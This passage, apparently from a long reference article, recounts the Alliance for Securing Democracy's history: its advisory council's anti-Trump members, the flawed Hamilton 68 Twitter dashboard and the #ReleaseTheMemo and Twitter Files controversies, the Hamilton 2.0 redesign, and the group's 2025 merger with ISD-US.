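Trump's supporters had the best reason to feel left out of the council. In March 2016, Republican foreign policy specialists declared that they could not support a ticket headed by Trump. Council members Chertoff, Kramer and Schake are among the 95 names in ENEWSPF's *Open Letter to Donald Trump from GOP National Security Leaders* (2016). All three also signed the *Statement by Former National Security Officials* that August, in which 50 former officials wrote that "None of us will vote for Donald Trump" and that he would be the most reckless president in American history.

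Kristol is on neither list, but he was a leading "Never Trump" Republican, one of those who refused to back the party's candidate. So four of the council's five Republicans had publicly opposed the Republican president.

The March letter does not support Carden's view that such people had rejected Trump because he was not militaristic enough. Its signatories complained that he swung between isolationism and "military adventurism", and objected to his support for torture, his trade wars, his rhetoric about Muslims and his admiration for Putin. They wrote that they had disagreed with one another about Iraq and Syria. One signatory insisted in FPRI's *A Nuclear-Armed Trump* (2016) that most of them, himself included, were not neoconservatives.

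Rogers was the exception, having advised Trump's transition team on national security for about six months. He left abruptly a week after the election. Two people close to the team told reporters that Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, had arranged his firing, according to the Greenfield Recorder. Rogers had joined through Chris Christie, the New Jersey governor, whose allies Kushner was reportedly pushing out. By the time the Alliance launched eight months later, Trump's circle had apparently dismissed the council member with the closest link to Trump.

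This was a serious weakness by the founders' own standard. Fly wanted to convince Republicans who did not believe in Russian interference, but those Republicans had little reason to trust members of their party who had called Trump unfit for office. He may not have had much choice, since few Trump loyalists in 2017 would have joined a group founded on a finding that Trump kept attacking.

Several members moved further from Trump afterwards. Kristol helped found The Bulwark, a political site. In National Review (2019), Victor Davis Hanson, who defended Trump, denounced the site's attacks on individual Trump supporters. Kristol and Schake both backed Biden in 2020. Schake did so in *We Worried Trump Would Endanger the U.S* (2020), though she wrote that she and her fellow signatories all had misgivings about policies Biden might pursue.

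Morell did the most to undermine the idea that concern about Russia was nonpartisan. In October 2020 he organised a letter by 51 former intelligence officials about emails from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. They wrote that the emails' release looked like a Russian information operation, but admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Ledgett, who had joined the council after its launch, also signed. News organisations later authenticated many of the emails, and prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

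In 2023 Morell told congressional investigators that a call from Antony Blinken, then advising the Biden campaign, had prompted the letter, and that one of his aims was to help Biden win. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the government to revoke the signatories' security clearances. The letter came more than three years after the council's launch, so it is not proof that the council was partisan from the start. But Morell had used a warning about foreign interference to help a candidate, after earlier warning that politics was keeping Americans from uniting against it.

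Rogers, by contrast, moved closer to Trump. He had sharply criticised Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, but by the 2024 Senate race he told Bridge Michigan that anyone who wanted to beat Democrats would be "for Mike Rogers and Donald Trump". He narrowly lost that race to the Democrat Elissa Slotkin (Michigan Public, *Republican Mike Rogers files petition signatures for spot on GOP August primary*, 2026). Trump endorsed his second Senate campaign in July 2025 (Solis, *Trump endorses Rogers in U.S. Senate race*, 2025), but Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026).

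## The Hamilton 68 dashboard and what became of the Alliance

On 2 August 2017, three weeks after its own launch, the Alliance put its first public tool, Hamilton 68, online. The "dashboard", a web page of automatically updated charts, showed what about 600 Twitter accounts were posting. Its name refers to *Federalist* No. 68, in which Alexander Hamilton discussed protecting American elections from foreign meddling. A Reuters report carried by Fortune on launch day, *This New Website Aims to Track Russian-Backed Propaganda on Twitter* (2017), described the tool as part of a growing effort outside government to make such meddling harder.

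Four outside researchers built the Hamilton 68 dashboard with Rosenberger. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, reportedly had the idea. The others were Andrew Weisburd, of the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security; Jonathon Morgan, who ran the company New Knowledge AI; and J.M. Berger, who studied how extremists used social media. The Alliance gave the project significant logistical and financial support, according to The Washington Times (2017).

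### How the researchers chose the accounts

The researchers began with three networks, each containing thousands of accounts. Berger described them that August in the German Marshall Fund's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*:

- users who spread disinformation in step with RT and Sputnik, two Russian state media outlets
- users who openly called themselves pro-Russian, and the connected followers who tweeted the same themes
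- accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others linked to Russian influence operations

They then scored each account on its interactions with the rest of its network. The most important score, "in-groupness", compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it. A high score meant the account closely resembled the accounts the researchers had started with. The full calculation could take months, so Berger and Morgan used machine learning to approximate it. To find bots, Berger looked for accounts with far more influence than expected for their follower counts, such as one with 5,000 followers that ranked alongside accounts with 100,000 or more.

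Berger and Morgan had developed much of this method to study supporters of the Islamic State on Twitter, and it suits that job better because few people share Islamic State propaganda without sympathising with the group. But plenty of Americans disliked Clinton, the FBI or air strikes on Syria for their own reasons, and their tweets could look a lot like Russian propaganda.

The finished list included three types of user. Some accounts probably belonged to Russian government operations. Others belonged to "patriotic" supporters of Russia with loose or no ties to its government. The rest belonged to people who had picked up Russian themes from the first two groups and very actively repeated them, perhaps unknowingly. The Alliance did not say how many accounts of each type it was tracking.

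Visitors saw tweets from official Russian outlets at the top of the page, with a short note on the day's themes. Charts below ranked the hashtags, topics and links that the 600 accounts were posting. One set showed the most tweeted items of the past 48 hours, and another showed those with the biggest percentage increase.

The Alliance kept the list secret. Berger argued that the users would change their behaviour if they knew someone was watching, which would make the tool useless. He also estimated that the list was at least 98 per cent accurate, so up to 12 accounts might not belong on it, and the team would not risk publicly accusing even one person wrongly. The German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* later added that it would be unethical to publicly connect people with disinformation campaigns when they might not know they were helping.

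Outsiders therefore could not test the 98 per cent figure. Rothrock (2017), in *Tracking Russian propaganda in real time*, called it "an easy claim to defend" as long as nobody could see the list. He thought the unwitting "amplifiers" were the weakest category, because Russian themes overlap with dissenting American opinion. He also wondered whether someone might hire a bot on the list to advertise shoes or vitamins, but dismissed this as a silly hypothetical. The worry was reasonable, because in 2018 the Alliance removed several accounts, mostly automated, after finding that they had changed purpose and were no longer relevant.

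Writing in The Nation the week of the launch, James Carden also objected to the top of the page. He looked at five tweets on display from Russian outlets, which linked to stories on subjects such as police brutality and a statement by Senator Lindsey Graham. None of the stories was fake news. The charts also ranked The Atlantic and Fox News alongside RT among the most linked sites. Carden concluded that the Alliance wanted to "police and narrow" acceptable political debate.

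He overstated his case about the links, because the Alliance had warned from the first day, in the German Marshall Fund's *Hamilton 68*, that a name or link on the page was not necessarily pro-Russian. But he was right that visitors could not tell from the charts whether an item appeared because Russia was pushing it or because it was in the news.

### How a hashtag could reach the top

A hashtag needed few uses to top the page. Schafer (2018) reports in *A View from the Digital Trenches*, the Alliance's review of the tool's first year, that the tracked accounts sent 26,123 tweets on 24 September 2017, when American football players protested during the national anthem. Their most popular hashtag, #TakeTheKnee, had 106 uses, or about one for every 250 tweets.

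The dashboard's charts counted hashtag uses only among the 600 tracked accounts, so they could not show who had started a hashtag or how popular it was on Twitter as a whole. If 53 of those accounts had belonged to ordinary Americans arguing about football, and each had used #TakeTheKnee twice, the resulting 106 uses would have put it in first place even if every Russian agent on the list had ignored it. The charts would have looked the same if all 106 uses had come from Russian trolls.

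Russian trolls did tweet about the protests. A Clemson University collection of tweets by the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm, contains 1,140 from that day. They came from 27 accounts and included only 68 different messages. Twenty-three of the accounts posted the same text at almost the same moment. This is good evidence of a coordinated operation, but it comes from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian, and the dashboard could not have supplied it.

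The percentage charts were even easier to misread, because a new hashtag always starts from almost nothing. A hashtag that goes from one use to 2,868 has grown by 286,700 per cent, a figure that appeared in a letter to Twitter and Facebook in January 2018.

### #ReleaseTheMemo

On 18 January 2018, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee voted to let all House members read a classified memo by their staff. The memo reportedly alleged that the FBI had misused its surveillance powers against a former Trump campaign adviser. Within hours, people on Twitter were demanding its publication under the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo, which quickly rose to the top of the Hamilton 68 dashboard.

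Bret Schafer, the Alliance's social media analyst, told Mother Jones that he had never seen a hashtag with so much activity behind it. But his later figures show that the tracked accounts sent 26,144 tweets on 19 January, only 21 more than on the day of the football protests. The accounts had changed the subject without tweeting much more overall.

News outlets picked up the story on 19 January. NBC News reported in its headline that "Russian bots, trolls" had endorsed the demand, and Business Insider reported in its own that "Russia-linked" accounts were working overtime to help Devin Nunes, the committee's Republican chairman. Feinstein and Schiff (2018) cited both stories, and one from Reuters, in the letter they released on 23 January. Dianne Feinstein was the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Adam Schiff held the same position on the House Intelligence Committee.

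Feinstein and Schiff wrote that, "if these reports are accurate", the country was witnessing "an ongoing attack by the Russian government". They asked Twitter and Facebook to find out how many accounts linked to Russian operations had joined the campaign, how often those accounts had posted, and how many real users had seen the posts. They wanted a public report within days, and they asked the companies to expose and deactivate any accounts that had broken the rules. The full text is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein, Schiff Request Twitter and Facebook Conduct Investigation of Russian Bot Activity* (2018).

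The letter also quoted a description of the tracked accounts as "believed to be operated by Kremlin-linked groups", which the Alliance had never claimed about the whole list. Some reporters were more careful. The Anchorage Daily News' *Top Democrats warn of ongoing attack by the Russian government* (2018) reported that Russia did not directly control many of the accounts and that some users were helping unwittingly.

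Twitter replied on 26 January that it had found no "significant activity connected to Russia" among tweets "posting original content" to the hashtag, according to the Washington Examiner. In a second letter, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein, Schiff Send Follow Up Letter to Twitter and Facebook* (2018), Feinstein and Schiff pointed out that the Alliance had described accounts amplifying other people's content, and that Twitter had not addressed retweets.

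Twitter's own staff were more categorical. Yoel Roth, later its head of trust and safety, checked the accounts behind the first 50 tweets with the hashtag. He wrote in an email quoted by The Daily Signal that some looked "spammy" but none showed signs of a tie to Russia. His check dealt only with who had started the campaign, but his colleagues also found that engagement was "overwhelmingly organic" and driven by prominent accounts such as WikiLeaks and Republican congressman Steve King, according to Taibbi's *Twitter Files #14* (2023). A member of Feinstein's staff agreed that it would be "helpful to know" how Hamilton 68 decided an account was Russian, but only after the first letter had gone out.

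Some Russian trolls did take part. Data that Twitter released about a year later contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts the company had tied to foreign influence operations, including the Internet Research Agency's. The Alliance's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* cites this data, but also quotes the Alliance's view from the time, that Russian-linked actors were probably "a very, very small percentage" of those using the hashtag. The trolls did not agree with one another. One posing as a Trump supporter called for the memo's release, and another posing as a Black Lives Matter activist mocked Republicans once it was out.

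Very little evidence therefore supported the idea of a Russian attack on Congress. Russian accounts joined a campaign that Americans had started and would almost certainly have carried on without them.

### The Twitter documents

Five years later the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard. Elon Musk, the company's new owner, had given Taibbi and several other writers access to its records. Taibbi reported in *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (Racket News, 27 January 2023) that Twitter had reconstructed the secret list in late 2017 by examining which accounts Hamilton 68 requested data about. Roth's team identified 644 accounts, 36 of them registered in Russia.

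That is about 5.6 per cent, so few of the accounts were Russian in the most obvious sense, and the headlines about Russian bots look foolish. The other 608 may still have had some connection with Russia, since a professional troll pretending to be American has every reason to register somewhere else. Twitter had told the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2018 that there were "technological limits" to what it could learn about a user's origin. Taibbi also emphasised that 86 per cent of the accounts tweeted in English, but this proves little, because the researchers had set out to sample Russia's English-language operations.

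The names on the list are more damaging. They included the conservative writer David Horowitz and Joe Lauria, who edited the left-leaning site Consortium News. Also listed was a British satirist, and a Twitter executive who followed the satirist's account could not remember it ever tweeting about Russia. Taibbi contacted several others, among them a Chicago lawyer who had written a book on the US Constitution. Twitter's staff thought most of the accounts belonged to "legitimate people". Roth found the selection "quite arbitrary" and tilted towards Trump's supporters. Twitter had its own reasons to play down Russian activity on its platform, but its staff could see registration data and signs of automation that the Alliance could not.

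The Alliance replied within days that it had always told people some of the accounts belonged to real users and many were outside Russia. It would not confirm any names, but said some of the people Taibbi had identified had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state accounts often retweeted. Writing for RT is at least relevant, but being retweeted by Russian state media is much weaker evidence, since nobody chooses who retweets them. In *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi (2023) complained that the Alliance had ignored his questions before publication.

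Parts of the reply are hard to reconcile with what the Alliance had written earlier. In 2017 Berger said the team had "manually reviewed the final list", but in 2023 the Alliance said it had not individually reviewed or verified all the accounts. Both statements could be true if the team skimmed the list without checking every account, but readers in 2017 would have expected more. The Alliance also said in 2023 that the top hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria almost every day. But Schafer had written in 2018 that such subjects were rarely the most discussed on any given day, and that most of the accounts were aimed at conservative supporters of Trump.

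Taibbi made mistakes too. He called the dashboard a scam, but the emails show that it was a bad measure and that some Twitter employees were angry, not that anyone intended to deceive. He also wrote that the dashboard had been a source for stories about Tulsi Gabbard's presidential campaign, but the Alliance had retired it in December 2018, before she announced she was running.

### Where the fault lay

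The method could show what a group of very active accounts with some affinity for Russian themes was talking about, but it could not identify Russian operations. The Alliance nevertheless called the page "Tracking Russian Influence Operations on Twitter" and put the qualifications in separate documents. Schafer admitted in 2018 that "Russian-linked" was "an imperfect description", because some of these accounts had no real link to Russia, but he still used the term throughout his report.

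Keeping the list secret made this much worse. The Alliance had good reasons not to publish the names, especially those of private citizens, but it could have let independent researchers check the list in confidence. They would have quickly recognised people like Horowitz and Lauria. Twitter's staff did recognise them, and Roth wanted to tell the Alliance "you release the list or we do". His colleagues preferred to give reporters off-the-record warnings, so the public didn't learn what the company knew until five years later.

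Reporters share the blame, because the warnings were public. In early 2018, Watts told BuzzFeed that he was "not convinced on this bot thing", and Salon (2018) repeated the remark. Some outlets still kept making claims about Russian bots. That spring, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a CNN commentator said that Hamilton 68 had found a dramatic rise in Russian bots tweeting about the Fox News host Laura Ingraham. The Alliance deserves credit for disputing such stories.

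But the Alliance cannot put most of the blame for misreading the dashboard on the press. Two members of its advisory council, Morell and Rogers, misread it themselves when they used it in The Washington Post to call the Keurig boycott a Russian attack. Reporters on deadline were bound to make the same kind of mistake.

The Post corrected several of its articles in May 2023. AllSides' *Washington Post forced to issue several corrections on 'Russian bot' stories* (2023) credits Taibbi's reporting for the corrections. Fox News noted that the Post called them "minor".

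### Hamilton 2.0

The Alliance replaced the dashboard in 2019 with Hamilton 2.0, which tracks only accounts and outlets that openly belong to a state. It covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian officials and state-funded media on Twitter, YouTube and news websites, as well as foreign ministries' press releases, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*. The Alliance published the list of Twitter accounts and said that "very frank" discussions with Roth's team had influenced the new dashboard's design.

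Hamilton 2.0 solved the main problem by tracking official accounts, such as the Russian foreign ministry's, which cannot be confused with those of ordinary Americans. It cannot detect the hidden trolls and bots that made people want a dashboard in the first place. The change was still worthwhile, because the first version had never reliably distinguished those trolls from real Americans.

### New directors and a wider mission

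Fly left in 2019 to run Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Zack Cooper, who had worked at the Pentagon and the White House under George W. Bush, replaced him as co-director alongside Rosenberger, so the Alliance still had a leader from each party's side. Cooper was an expert on Asia, and the German Marshall Fund's *Zack Cooper Joins GMF as Co-Director of the Alliance for Securing Democracy* emphasised his work on China's use of economic pressure. Rosenberger also had a background in Asia policy, so two China specialists now led the Alliance.

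Rosenberger joined the Biden White House in January 2021 as senior director for China at the National Security Council. She later chaired the American Institute in Taiwan, through which the United States conducts unofficial relations with the island. Laura Thornton, who came from the democracy organisation International IDEA, became the Alliance's director in May 2021. David Salvo, the deputy who had helped present the Blueprint in 2018, was managing director when the Alliance closed.

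By then its staff were also working on artificial intelligence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *In The News* records that before the 2024 presidential election they listed the "weaponization" of AI among the growing threats to the vote. In 2025 WIRED used research by the Alliance and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to report that chatbots were repeating Russian state propaganda from organisations under sanctions. The Guardian also drew on the two groups' work to report how far the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, had penetrated English-language sites. In both cases Russian material reaches people who never visit a Russian site and may not know where it came from.

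The Alliance and the fact-checking organisation Factchequeado, which led the investigation, found a similar case in Mexico, where the online magazine of a journalists' club had taken two-thirds of its content from Russian and Cuban state media since April 2025. The researchers could trace these articles to named outlets, whereas Hamilton 68's builders had to guess people's loyalties from their tweets.

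### The merger

On 4 December 2025 the Alliance and ISD-US, the American arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, announced that they would merge on 1 January 2026 under ISD-US's name. The institute studies extremism and online harms as well as state propaganda. The two had already worked together to build a tool that maps Russian propaganda networks and to study how RT got around restrictions in Europe.

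In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *ISD-US and the Alliance for Securing Democracy announce merger* (2025), the institute's president, Sasha Havlicek, said that combining the two groups' expertise was urgent because "the sector has been significantly weakened". She did not explain what had weakened it, and the announcement did not discuss either group's finances. Salvo called the merger "a force multiplier" for the Alliance's research and policy work. The combined team planned to monitor threats and offer training and policy support, including to US state and local bodies.

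In a farewell message in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, Salvo acknowledged that the merger was the Alliance's "end as a formal initiative". The Alliance's team thanked GMF in the same announcement for giving it a platform for eight years. The Alliance has kept its website online as an archive.
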